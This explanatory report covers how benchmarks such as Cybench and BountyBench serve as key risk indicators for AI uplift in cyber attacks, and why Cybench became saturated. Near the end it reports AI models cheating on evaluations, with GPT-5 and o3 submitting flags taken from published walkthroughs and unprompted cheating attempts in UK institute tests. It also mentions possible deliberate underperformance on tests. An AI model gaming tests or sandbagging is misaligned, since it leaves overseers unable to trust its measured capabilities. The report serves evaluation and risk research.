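# Key risk indicators for AI uplift in cyber attacks, and whether benchmarks such as Cybench can stand in for it

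## What are key risk indicators and AI uplift?

A key risk indicator is a measurement used as evidence about a risk that nobody can observe directly. In work on AI and cyber attacks, the measurement is usually a test score. Developers and outside researchers give an AI model a set of hacking tasks, count how many it solves, and treat the count as evidence of how much the model would help someone break into real computer systems. This help is called uplift, which is the difference between what attackers achieve with AI and what the same attackers would achieve without it.

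The term "key risk indicator" comes from operational risk management. In banking, operational risk is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. The 2010 draft of the Basel Committee's *Sound Practices for the Management and Supervision of Operational Risk* lists these indicators as a tool for monitoring the main drivers of a bank's exposure. Banks often pair them with triggers that prompt action when risk leaves an acceptable range. The committee's current guidance, *Operational risk* (2026), uses the word "metrics" instead, and its simplest example is a count of past events.

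### Why the evidence has to be indirect

A bank keeps records of its own losses, so over the years it can check whether a rise in an indicator came before losses. People who apply key risk indicators to AI have far less data for such a check. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) defines key risk indicators as quantifiable measurements of an AI system's behaviour that can serve as indirect evidence for the quantities in a risk model. It uses indirect evidence because direct evidence, such as the rate at which a given event occurs in the real world, is lacking.

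Suppose an AI company wants to know how often ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, would succeed if the criminals had its newest model. It would need a count of attempts with and without the model, including failures, but nobody has one. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) points out that attackers publish very little, and mostly about their successes. Victims can report only the attacks they notice, and they often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Figures for each step of an attack, broken down by type of attacker and defender, are rare.

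The public record is even thinner for the most capable attackers. The research organisation RAND consulted national security experts for a 2024 report on protecting AI models from theft, and many of them said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An estimate based only on detected operations would therefore be too low. A model has no record of attacks at all before its release, which is when its developer most needs an estimate.

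### Capability, uplift and risk

Capability is what a model can do, such as finding a flaw in a program or writing code that exploits it. Uplift is what the model adds for a particular attacker. Risk is the likelihood and size of the harm that follows. A test measures capability, and estimating uplift, and then risk, requires information at each step that the test does not provide.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues treat capability as a source of risk, not as risk itself. They calculate risk by multiplying how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events by the chance that the sequence is completed and by the harm if it is. For deliberate misuse, they split the first term in two, which gives four risk factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each attacker makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm per success.

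In a hypothetical example, 100 criminal groups each attempt ten attacks a year, one attempt in twenty succeeds, and each success costs the victim $200,000. That makes 1,000 attempts and 50 successes a year, for an expected annual harm of $10 million.

If those groups had no significant help from AI, the $10 million would be the baseline, the level of harm against which uplift is measured. Murray, Quarks and colleagues estimate their baselines from historical rates, case studies and expert review. They assume that any AI available to attackers in the baseline world could not solve even the easiest of their test tasks. They support this by noting that most of their statistics predate widespread use of AI by attackers, and that in May 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. Since GPT-4o did solve some tasks, the assumption holds only roughly.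 The assumption also becomes harder to satisfy over time, because once attackers use AI routinely, new incident data include its effects, and older data describe defences and criminal markets that have since changed.

### Attackers and the steps of an attack

Uplift depends on who receives the help, so researchers need a way to describe attackers. The most common one in this field is RAND's scale of operational capacity, which runs from OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reprints the definitions, which compare each operation to a team with a certain amount of time and money.

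| Level | Roughly comparable to | Time | Budget up to | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security specialist | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major criminal groups; also insiders, who have fewer resources but more access |
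| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, with state resources | A year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Each level includes the abilities of those below it. The scale rates operations, not the people behind them. A leading state, for example, can run OC4 operations more than a hundred times a year and reserve OC5 for a handful of targets. Murray, Quarks and colleagues extend the scale to people, using "OC3 actor" for one whose most capable operations are OC3.

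An attack chain is the sequence of steps an attacker must complete, from first access to the final goal. For example, stealing a company's data may require getting into one machine, moving from there to others, finding the files and copying them out unnoticed.

Many researchers name these steps with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE compiles from real-world observations. *Get Started*, MITRE's introduction to the catalogue, describes tactics as the "why" of an action and techniques as the "how". For example, phishing, the use of deceptive messages, is a technique for achieving the tactic Initial Access. Murray, Quarks and colleagues used a version with 14 tactics. MITRE has since split one of them, Defense Evasion, into Stealth and Defense Impairment, in April 2026 (*Updates*, 2026). Attackers skip some tactics, repeat others and take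 them in varying order, so the list is not a sequence that a typical attack follows.

Chains matter for uplift because a single hard step can hold back the whole attack. If an attack requires five steps, and the attacker has a 90% chance of completing each of four steps on reaching it but only a 5% chance at the other, the whole attack has about a 3.3% chance of success. A model that made the four easy steps certain would raise that to 5%, while one that only doubled the chance at the hard step would raise it to about 6.6%. The first model might well look more impressive on a broad test of hacking skill because it performs perfectly on four of the five steps.

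The same reasoning explains how a very capable model can give an expert team little uplift. Suppose a model can write, within minutes, working code that exploits a publicly known flaw in common office software. A hobbyist who could never have written that code can now attempt an attack with it. A state agency with hundreds of specialists already has the code, or could write it in an afternoon. The agency's harder problem may be staying unnoticed for months inside a closely watched network. If the model doesn't help with that, it saves the agency at most an afternoon's work, even though the model and its test score are the same as in the hobbyist's case.

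One of the nine risk models that Murray, Quarks and colleagues built, for espionage by an OC5 actor, is consistent with this. With the AI of late 2025, the estimated risk fell below the baseline. The reasoning was that AI tools would cause friction for such a team and might mislead it. The estimated decreases in the individual risk factors were small, but together they had a large effect on the total. This is weak evidence, because the estimates came from a language model playing the part of security experts, and part of the fall probably reflects the overly narrow ranges it gave. The researchers call their results illustrative, and they did not find that uplift shrinks steadily as attackers become more skilled. The example of the hobbyist and the agency shows something that can happen, but how often it happens is an empirical question.

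### Three kinds of uplift

AI can change an attacker's results in more than one way, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uplift. Efficacy uplift concerns the chance that an attack works:

Efficacy uplift = expected chance of attack success with AI ÷ expected chance of attack success at baseline

Volume uplift concerns the number of attacks:

Volume uplift = (attackers × attempts per attacker, with AI) ÷ (attackers × attempts per attacker, at baseline)

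Suppose that AI draws 20 new groups into the invented example, for a total of 120. Each group now makes 15 attempts a year instead of ten, and the success rate rises from 5% to 6%. Efficacy uplift is 6 ÷ 5, or 1.2, and volume uplift is 1,800 ÷ 1,000, or 1.8. Multiplying the two gives 2.16, so successful attacks rise from 50 to 108 a year. If the harm per success stays the same, expected harm rises from $10 million to $21.6 million. Most of the increase in this example comes from volume, which someone who looked only at whether AI makes each attack better would miss.

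The number of attempts can matter even when each one is unlikely to succeed. RAND's feasibility scores for different kinds of attack refer to a single operation, and RAND cautions that the chance of at least one success is higher when many attempts are likely. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is about 63%.

An uplift ratio is hard to interpret without the baseline probability of success. A team that already succeeds 80% of the time can never show an efficacy uplift above 1.25, however good the model, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. An amateur whose chance rises from 0.1% to 0.5% shows a fivefold uplift but still fails 199 times out of 200. If attackers of a given kind could not carry out the attack at all without the model, the baseline is zero and the ratio is undefined.

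Target uplift is the ability to attack larger, more valuable or better defended victims than before. It has no simple formula. A criminal group that switches from small firms to large ones may make fewer attempts and fail more often, which would lower both the efficacy and volume ratios even as the harm grows. To look for target uplift, Murray, Quarks and colleagues paired scenarios that differ in the size of the victim, such as ransomware against small and large companies, and compared how the numbers of attackers and successful attacks changed in each. In the infrastructure scenarios, attackers shifted towards large facilities, but successful attacks on large facilities increased less than those on small ones.

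### From puzzles to attacks

Many tests in this field consist of capture-the-flag tasks, which are security puzzles of the kind used in hacking competitions. The player exploits a planted weakness to recover a secret string, the "flag". These tasks are easy to score because the player either recovers the string or does not. Unlike a real system, each puzzle is guaranteed to contain a weakness that the player can find.

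Real attackers often exploit flaws that the software's maker has already announced and fixed, hoping the victim has not installed the fix. A zero-day vulnerability is more valuable. It is a software flaw unknown to those responsible for fixing it, who have therefore had zero days to do so. A person or model searching for one does not know in advance whether the program contains a usable flaw. Even a zero-day usually provides only one step in an attack, and the attacker still has to complete the others against defenders who may notice and respond.

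A developer can easily score a model on hacking tasks before anyone outside the company has used it. But developers, governments and defenders want to know how much uplift the model would give real attackers. That uplift depends on the attacker, the target and the whole chain of steps between them. Can a score on tasks like those in Cybench stand in for it, and if so, for which attackers and which parts of an attack?

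## Which measurements can serve as indicators of uplift?

Murray, Barrett and colleagues consider four families of measurement that could serve as key risk indicators: benchmarks, red-teaming, uplift trials and incident reports. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks, such as Cybench, used to score different AI systems in a comparable way. In red-teaming, experts try to get a system to behave in specific harmful ways under controlled conditions. An uplift trial measures how well people perform a task with and without AI. An incident report documents a real event that an AI system contributed to.

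| Indicator | What it observes | How direct the evidence of uplift is | Cost | How fast it goes out of date | Use for future models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Which tasks an AI system solves, usually working alone | Indirect: no human attacker and no comparison without AI | Low; mostly automated | Slowly, until leading models near the top score | Unsolved tasks can stand for abilities that no model has yet |
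| Red-teaming | What experts can get a system to do | Partial: shows what skilled users can obtain, usually without a comparison | High | With each new model | Little |
| Uplift trials | People's results with and without AI | Most direct, for the people and tasks in the trial | High; some trials are infeasible | With each new model | Little, unless experts reason from imagined results |
| Incident reports | Real attacks that involved AI | Real attackers and victims, but rarely a comparison without AI | Cheap to read, but reports are scarce | As attackers change models | Little |

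### Why the researchers chose benchmarks

Murray, Barrett and colleagues call red-teaming and uplift trials the most comprehensive options, but they built their method on benchmarks, mainly for practical reasons. Red-teaming and uplift trials take a lot of work to design and run, and the results apply only to the model tested, which a newer one may soon replace. Some trials are impossible to run. Murray, Quarks and colleagues give the example of OC5 actors, the most capable state teams, attacking espionage targets. Nobody could recruit such a team for a realistic experiment.

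In December 2025 the researchers judged that there were too few incident reports involving AI for robust statistics, and that the existing ones might reveal little about new models. More reports have since become available. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), for instance, studied how attackers use AI by analysing 832 accounts at the AI company Anthropic. But more reports do not provide the missing comparison. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), incident and threat-intelligence reports rarely allow anyone to attribute a trend to AI with confidence, because other factors may explain it.

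*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry group that observed 274,681 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1,130,393 in the same quarter of 2025, a rise of 311%. AI became much better at writing convincing messages over that period, but we cannot determine from these totals how much of the rise it caused.

Benchmarks cost little to run, and evaluators can use them on almost any model. They also help with forecasting. In one approach, researchers ask specialists how likely an attacker would be to succeed at a given step if a model could solve every task up to a given difficulty. The specialists can answer even for tasks that no current model solves. When a new model appears, its developer runs the benchmark and looks up the matching estimate.

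Murray, Barrett and colleagues report that the specialists' part of the procedure can still take up to a month of part-time work for a single risk model. Reusing the same answers for successive AI models saves time later.

Forecasters can also consider hypothetical results of uplift trials. Murray, Barrett and colleagues cite work by Luca Righetti and John Halstead that estimates how much a risk would grow if a trial produced a certain result. The advantage of a benchmark is that researchers can check whether a new model has reached the hypothetical result by running the benchmark, without having to conduct another trial.

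Most benchmarks also test the AI without a human partner, which weakens them as evidence of uplift. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) separates uplift, where AI works with a human attacker, from autonomy, where AI carries out the attack itself. A model working alone may get stuck on something a person could easily handle, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists among the ways benchmarks can understate real risk. Benchmarks can also overstate risk, since a novice may not know what to ask a capable model for, or may not notice when its answer is wrong.

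A score can also be too low because the testers did not bring out everything the model can do, or because the model deliberately underperformed. Murray, Barrett and colleagues warn that such an error would affect all their risk models, because each uses benchmark scores as an input.

### What makes a benchmark suitable

The researchers set six criteria. Three concern the quality of the evidence: a benchmark should be unsaturated, accepted by other researchers and relevant to the risk. The other three make the estimates easier to produce, and the researchers say later work could relax them.

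A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so near the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. It also has no tasks hard enough to measure the abilities of future models. Saturation can come from real growth in ability or from training on the test material, and such training makes a high score overstate what the model can do. Of the two benchmarks the cyber study eventually used, Cybench had less room for scores to rise. Around October 2025, the best results the study used were 55% on Cybench, from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 12.5% on BountyBench, from OpenAI's o3.

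Murray, Barrett and colleagues judge whether researchers accept a benchmark as a meaningful measure by how often others cite it and whether it appears on influential leaderboards. Cybench did well on this criterion because Anthropic reports Cybench scores when it releases models. But popularity is a rough guide to quality. It can also conflict with the requirement that a benchmark be unsaturated, because the tasks and solutions of a widely circulated benchmark are more likely to end up in training data.

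Relevance means the tasks correspond to what attackers do in the risk scenario. Specialists check this before anyone makes estimates. This criterion is the most closely tied to an indicator's purpose. It is also the hardest to meet, because a risk model includes quantities, such as the size of a ransom, that no hacking task resembles.

The researchers also require scoring by fixed rules. In many benchmarks, a second AI model grades the answers. If its developer updates that model, the same answer may get a different grade, and old scores are no longer comparable with new ones. A capture-the-flag task avoids this because it is scored by checking whether the submitted string matches the secret one.

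Tasks should be realistic and self-contained, which excludes tests made up of hundreds of multiple-choice questions. A specialist would have to combine many small answers to judge what they imply about an attack, whereas one substantial task shows more concretely what a model can do.

Finally, it must be possible to rank the tasks by difficulty, so that a model that solves a hard task can also solve all the easier ones. Specialists can then consider only the hardest task a model solves. The researchers count a task as solved if the model succeeds in more than nine attempts out of ten. A real model may fail an easy task and solve a harder one, so Murray, Quarks and colleagues have to approximate when they place it on the scale.

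### From 24 benchmarks to two

Murray, Quarks and colleagues screened 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and kept only Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench is a set of 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Most of the others failed the criteria, often because they consisted of multiple-choice questions or relied on an AI model for grading. Neither reason obviously applies to NYU CTF Bench, which consists of capture-the-flag tasks, as Cybench does, so it presumably fell short on something else, such as a usable measure of difficulty.

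The researchers say both benchmarks meet all their criteria except relevance to some parts of the risk models. However, BountyBench needed extra work on difficulty.

### Putting tasks in order of difficulty

Cybench measures a task's difficulty by its First Solve Time, which is how long the fastest human team took to complete it in competition. Murray, Quarks and colleagues use this measure directly but call it noisy. A tedious task can take a long time without being technically hard, and the fastest team may not be typical. First Solve Time also doesn't match the stated criterion, which defines difficulty by how often AI models succeed. A task that takes people hours may be easy for a model, or the reverse.

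For BountyBench the researchers considered stand-ins such as the size of the reward paid for finding the flaw, but these often failed to match how hard the tasks were. They therefore had a language model rank the tasks in four ways:

- It gave each task a difficulty score.
- It estimated how long a person would need for each task.
- It picked the easiest task from the full list, removed it, and repeated this until none remained.
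- It did the same starting from the hardest task.

They combined the four rankings by Borda count, a voting method that awards points for each position in a list. With three tasks, for example, the hardest task in each ranking gets two points, the next gets one and the easiest gets none. If task A comes first in three rankings and second in the other, it has seven points. If B comes first once, second twice and last once, it has four. C then comes second once and last three times, so it has one. The combined order from hardest to easiest is A, B, C.

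A Borda count evens out errors that differ between rankings, but it does much less to correct errors they share. Four rankings by a language model may well share some, because a model that misinterprets a task may misplace it every time. As a check, the researchers asked a cybersecurity expert to rank some of the tasks and compared the expert's order with the model's. Murray, Barrett and colleagues describe the general procedure with three rankings instead of four, and report a high correlation between expert and automated orders.

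Some doubt remains about the final ranking of tasks by difficulty. When the researchers later used language models to simulate expert estimates, the models sometimes predicted less uplift from a harder task than from an easier one, which should be impossible if being able to solve the harder task implies being able to solve all the easier ones. Murray, Quarks and colleagues suggest that the simulated experts' judgments of difficulty may have been more accurate than the ranking, or that the simulated experts may have responded to how relevant each task seemed to the attack step.

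The researchers then reduced each benchmark to five tasks to keep the work manageable. They took tasks at regular intervals along the ranked list, and swapped some for close neighbours to add skills the sample lacked. Their model of ransomware attacks on small companies has ten risk factors that need estimates, so even with five tasks per factor, each expert had to provide 50 sets of estimates in each round.

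### Matching benchmarks to risk factors

Each risk factor gets one benchmark, the one with the most tasks relevant to it. In general, Murray, Quarks and colleagues use Cybench for factors that involve cryptography or creative use of tools, and BountyBench for those that involve exploiting flaws in working systems. For ransomware attacks on small companies, this produced an even split:

| Risk factor | Benchmark | Researchers' reason |
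|---|---|---|
| Initial Access (getting in) | BountyBench | Some tasks exploit applications exposed to the internet |
| Execution (running malicious code) | BountyBench | Tasks use a realistic working environment |
| Privilege Escalation (gaining higher permissions) | BountyBench | Some tasks target this step specifically |
| Lateral Movement (reaching other machines) | Cybench | Neither fits well, but a few tasks involve several servers |
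| Impact (locking the files) | Cybench | Cryptography tasks relate to encryption |
| Extortion | Cybench | Neither fits well, but the quality of encryption may affect negotiations |
| Number of attackers | BountyBench | Easier early steps should attract more attackers |
| Attempts per attacker | BountyBench | Easier early steps should allow more attempts |
| Cost of recovery | Cybench | The encryption affects how much it costs to recover data |
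| Ransom paid | Cybench | Effective encryption may affect payment, but the link is probably weak |

The match is closest for technical steps such as privilege escalation and becomes weak towards the bottom of the table. A model's skill at cryptography puzzles is little help in predicting whether a company will pay a ransom, which depends on things like the company's backups and finances. The researchers themselves suggest that the size of the ransom may not belong among the factors that AI changes. BountyBench also doesn't measure anything close to the number of attackers, which depends on how criminals respond when an attack becomes easier.

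The choice of benchmark may affect the results. The human experts' estimates of uplift rose more steeply from the easiest to the hardest task on BountyBench than on Cybench. Murray, Quarks and colleagues could not tell whether BountyBench is more relevant to its risk factors or its five tasks cover a wider range of difficulty. They suggest that future work check whether experts predict little uplift however hard the task. If so, the benchmark may be the wrong one for that risk factor, or its tasks may be too similar in difficulty.

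Using several benchmarks for each factor would give experts more information, but it would also multiply the number of questions. With five tasks from one benchmark, an expert considers five levels of ability. With five tasks from each of two benchmarks, there would be 25 combinations to consider, and a third benchmark would raise that to 125. The researchers propose combining several indicators into a single underlying measure of ability but have not yet done so.

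### The gap in social engineering

Murray, Quarks and colleagues acknowledge that they had no suitable benchmark for social engineering, which means deceiving people into handing over information or access. They used Cybench or BountyBench instead, assuming that a model able to solve harder hacking tasks would also be more capable at other things. This may be true in general, but a model could get better at finding software flaws without improving as much at deceiving people.

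Of the study's nine scenarios, phishing by amateurs and data theft by individual professionals showed the largest estimated increases in the number of attacks. Phishing is social engineering, so its estimate is based on benchmarks that don't test the main skill involved.

The selection criteria probably contribute to the problem. A phishing email has no secret string to recover, so someone has to judge how convincing it is, and an AI judge would break the rule on fixed scoring. Researchers can instead send messages to people and count who clicks. Jackson and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI-automated phishing had a 54% click rate, about the same as human experts and well above the 12% for conventional phishing. A click rate is much closer to a real attack than a puzzle score is, but measuring it requires human participants for each new model, so it has the same drawbacks as an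 uplift trial.

Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, also propose a wider set of indicators for phishing. They would estimate how far AI automates attacks by combining tests of planning and tool use with the price and availability of criminal AI services. They would estimate growth in the number of attacks from historical counts and studies of how many attackers AI could raise to a higher skill level. They also include measures of defence, such as how much less accurate email filters become when AI personalises the messages and how long defenders take to contain an attack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues, by contrast, did not model how defenders might respond to AI.

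The Berkeley researchers would feed these measurements into a Bayesian network, a model of linked probabilities that updates with new evidence. Different kinds of evidence could then inform the same estimate. They argue that no single benchmark can determine whether a model has crossed an intolerable level of risk. However, their network is only an illustration, and they say no standard method yet exists for turning test results into the probabilities it needs.

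### Indicators under development

Murray and colleagues are now working to add cyber ranges, transcript analysis and incident trackers to their risk models. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an AI model can attempt a whole attack. Unlike separate puzzles, it can test whether the model connects the steps. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) recommends making ranges a core part of risk evaluation for the most advanced AI. Its own tests cover breaking into web applications and what an attacker does after gaining access, but not every kind of attack. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* similarly uses 32 simulated environments to test whether AI can carry out attacks autonomously. Both sets of tests measure what AI systems do by themselves, not how much they would help a person.

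Transcript analysis means studying the record of what a model did during a test. Two models with the same score may have failed for different reasons. If one stopped at an error that any user could have fixed, while the other never found the vulnerability, the first would probably be more useful to an attacker.

Incident trackers collect reports of real attacks over time and could help researchers choose better indicators. For example, Guru and colleagues compared real cases with the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue and found patterns that challenge the common practice of judging how dangerous attackers are by their technical sophistication or by the number of different techniques they use.

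Incident data and uplift trials can also be used to check estimates based on benchmarks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues want to publish predictions before uplift trials and then compare them with the results. They also use one of their risk models to predict that, once AI models saturate BountyBench, criminal groups will on average each carry out substantially more attacks that both steal and lock a victim's data. The rise should be large enough for companies that track attacks to notice, so their data could be used to test the prediction. Attributing the rise to AI would still be difficult, because new models keep appearing while attack rates change for other reasons.

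## What does Cybench measure, and what can its scores still show?

Cybench measures whether an AI system can solve puzzles from human hacking competitions. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) built it from 40 capture-the-flag tasks used in four competitions: HackTheBox, SekaiCTF, Glacier and HKCert. Earlier collections came from contests for high-school and university students, so the Stanford researchers chose professional-level tasks, released between 2022 and 2024.

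The tasks cover cryptography, web security, reverse engineering (working out how a compiled program functions), forensics (reconstructing events from files and logs), exploitation (taking control of a flawed program) and a miscellaneous category. An easy task may involve a program that fails to check user input. The hardest is a cryptography problem that requires several insights into a flawed encryption scheme, and the fastest human team took almost 25 hours to solve it.

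### How a test run works

The model receives a short description of the goal and a set of files. For a website task, it might receive the site's source code and the address of a server running the site. In one such task, the source code contains a dummy flag and only the server holds the real one, so the model has to carry out the attack as well as understand it.

The model works in Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security tools. It issues a command, receives the result and chooses the next command, until it submits an answer or runs out of steps. A program then checks whether the model has produced the correct flag, and scores the task one if it has and zero if it hasn't.

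That describes an unguided run, which produces the score people usually quote. A guided run measures partial progress by breaking the task into questions that lead towards the flag, such as which file contains the flaw. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 10% of the tasks unguided but answered 46.8% of the guiding questions correctly, the highest share among the eight models in the original study.

### First Solve Time

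Cybench's First Solve Times record how long the fastest human team took to solve each task, and they range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Other collections, including NYU's, instead use the points that organisers assigned to each task before the event, based on how hard they expected it to be.

First Solve Time predicted the models' results well in 2024. At least one model solved 73% of the tasks with a time of up to 11 minutes, and no model solved any of the longer ones unguided. A year later, success still fell as the times rose, but less sharply. Murray, Quarks and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 99% of the tasks under 21 minutes, 50% of those between 21 and 90 minutes, and 14% of the longer ones.

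First Solve Time can also misstate difficulty because some tasks are tedious and some teams are unusually fast. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes a cryptography task from a 2025 competition that the fastest team solved in 25 minutes. The median time was 5 hours and 52 minutes, and 336 of the 368 active teams never solved it. By First Solve Time alone, the task would look moderately difficult. These times also run from when the organisers published the task, so they include any hours a team spent asleep or working on something else.

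First Solve Time also reflects the speed of a team of practised competitors rather than one person. Anthropic roughly estimates how long one person would need for its own hacking challenges, and warns that these estimates differ from first solve times. A model that solves an "11-minute" task may therefore be doing work that would take an ordinary security specialist much longer.

### From 12.5% to 100%

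In the original study, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, solving seven of the 40 tasks (17.5%), and GPT-4o solved five. Scores rose slowly at first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored about 20%, and OpenAI's o3-mini led Cybench's public leaderboard with 22.5%. The leaderboard then fell out of date, and later scores come from system cards, the reports developers publish on the abilities and risks of new models.

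| Date | Model | Score | Tasks attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 12.5% | 40 |
| 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 40 |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55% | 37 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 82% | 39 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 37 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 100% | 35 |

Zhang, Perry and colleagues intended Cybench to stay relevant for years, but it lasted about 18 months as a test of the leading models. In February 2026, Anthropic declared it saturated because Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded in nearly every attempt. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview solved each of the 35 tasks it was given in all ten attempts, and Anthropic called the benchmark "no longer sufficiently informative" about the most advanced models.

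Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, no longer includes Cybench among its cyber tests, which are mainly tests on real software. The summary of the later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also names other tests but not Cybench.

People outside Anthropic had reached similar conclusions. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, Constantin (2026) reports that David Slater, co-founder of the security testing firm Armadin, considered the public cyber benchmarks "totally saturated" by late 2025. His company's AI agents had beaten all of them within four weeks. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* says only that capture-the-flag tests "may be approaching saturation". The problem extends beyond hacking. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's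 AI Index that evaluations meant to last for years now saturate within months.

### Why scores from different reports may not match

Anthropic has published three different Cybench scores for Claude Opus 4.5. The model scored 82% on 39 tasks in its own system card in November 2025, 79% on 37 tasks in the Opus 4.6 card, and 89% on 35 tasks in the Mythos Preview card. The model had not changed, but the set of tasks had. Before the third report, Anthropic also discovered that its grading had marked some correct answers as wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also has two published scores, 55% and 60%.

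Anthropic left out between one and five of Cybench's 40 tasks because of limits on infrastructure and time, so anyone comparing its scores with others has to decide how to count the missing tasks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues found 42 tasks in Cybench's code repository, two more than in the paper. They counted the five tasks missing from Sonnet 4.5's results as failures, which lowered its score from 55% (about 20 of 37) to 48% (about 20 of 42). Counted the same way, Mythos Preview would score about 83% (35 of 42).

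**Number of attempts.** Evaluators use "pass@1" for the average success rate of single attempts and "pass@30" for the share of tasks a model solves at least once in 30 attempts. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability *p*, then:

Chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt would have a 65% chance of solving it within ten attempts and a 96% chance within 30. In the original study, GPT-4o's score rose from 12.5% with one attempt to 17.5% with the best of three. Opus 4.6 scored 93% at pass@1 and 100% at pass@30.

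Which figure is more relevant depends on the attack. A model that succeeds once in 30 attempts helps an attacker who can retry easily without being noticed, but an attacker whose first failure would alert the victim needs a model that succeeds the first time.

Zhang, Perry and colleagues tested their two best models in four set-ups, allowing three attempts per task. In the standard set-up, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both scored 17.5%. With a more flexible command terminal, Claude's score rose to 20% and GPT-4o's fell to 10%. The researchers suggest that extra tools let a model do more but also complicate the work. Each of the 40 tasks is worth 2.5 percentage points, so small gaps between models may mean little.

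The 2024 runs allowed 15 steps per unguided task, and at each step the model received only its original instructions and a record of its last three steps. Anthropic's later set-up included a code editor and several simultaneous terminal sessions. Some of the rise from 12.5% to 100% may come from these better test conditions. Scores within a single report are more comparable. Anthropic's February 2026 card reports 60% for Sonnet 4.5, 79% for Opus 4.5 and 93% for Opus 4.6, which is good evidence of rapid progress between models released a few months apart.

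Safety training can also lower a score, because a model that refuses a task fails it, whatever its ability. To reduce refusals, Zhang, Perry and colleagues told each model that it was a cybersecurity expert taking part in a challenge, but two Claude models still refused some tasks.

### Published solutions and other shortcuts

After a competition, organisers and players often publish written solutions to the tasks. These may end up in a model's training data, or the model may find them online during a test.

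Zhang, Perry and colleagues chose recent tasks to reduce the risk that models had seen them in training. Nearly half the tasks appeared after December 2023, when the training data of seven of their eight models ended. The eighth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had training data up to April 2024. Almost all the successful unguided runs by the other seven were on tasks that were new to the model. The choice of tasks no longer reduces this risk for 2026 models, because even the newest Cybench tasks came out before those models' training data ended.

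In reported results on the NYU collection, Claude 3 beat the median human score on tasks from the 2022 finals but earned no points on those from 2023, which appeared after its training data ended. The 2023 tasks may also have been harder, but a fall to zero suggests that the 2022 score depended partly on memory.

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, late 2025) gives direct evidence of models looking up answers. It describes a search through old test records at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The paper defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators implemented it, so a model can cheat without intending to deceive.

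CAISI found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a Cybench task by using a published solution, and one in which o3 did so. In one of the GPT-5 cases, the model downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for text formatted like a flag and submitted the result. CAISI had also accidentally left a flag in a configuration file that the models could open. All 14 models in one part of the analysis tried to guess flags from clues in the task description, but none of the guesses was right.

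Models cheated successfully in at least 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench records. The search tool could miss cases, so the true rate may be higher, but a rate anywhere near 0.3% cannot explain scores above 90%. Cheating could be more common in other conditions, particularly when a newer model has unrestricted internet access.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found more frequent attempts to cheat in its own cyber tests of newer models. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, although nobody had prompted the models to cheat. The institute found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried. Because an attempt can fail, these figures don't measure how much cheating raised the scores, but they do mean that evaluators need to read a test's records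 before trusting its result.

### Results from live competitions

A live competition avoids the problem of published solutions because its tasks are new. In 2025, Reworr and colleagues at the research organisation Palisade entered GPT-5 in three competitions. It came 25th of 368 active teams in the qualifying round of ASIS CTF, one of the year's most highly rated events. The teams just above and below it were ranked third and seventh in the world. GPT-5 also came 49th of 474 in CorCTF and 43rd of 518 in the qualifying round of snakeCTF.

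The three tasks the researchers analysed in detail each took GPT-5 about 20 to 35 minutes. The organisers' figures are available for two of them, and fewer than one team in ten solved each. One of those two was the cryptography task with the median time of nearly six hours.

GPT-5 had some human help. The researchers pasted the tasks into ChatGPT or used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When ChatGPT produced a wrong solution, they showed it the error message and it corrected the mistake. But they did not supply the ideas, and GPT-5 could not have memorised the answers. By late 2025, a widely available model could therefore solve unfamiliar puzzles that defeated most human teams, which makes it very unlikely that memorisation explains most of the rise in Cybench scores.

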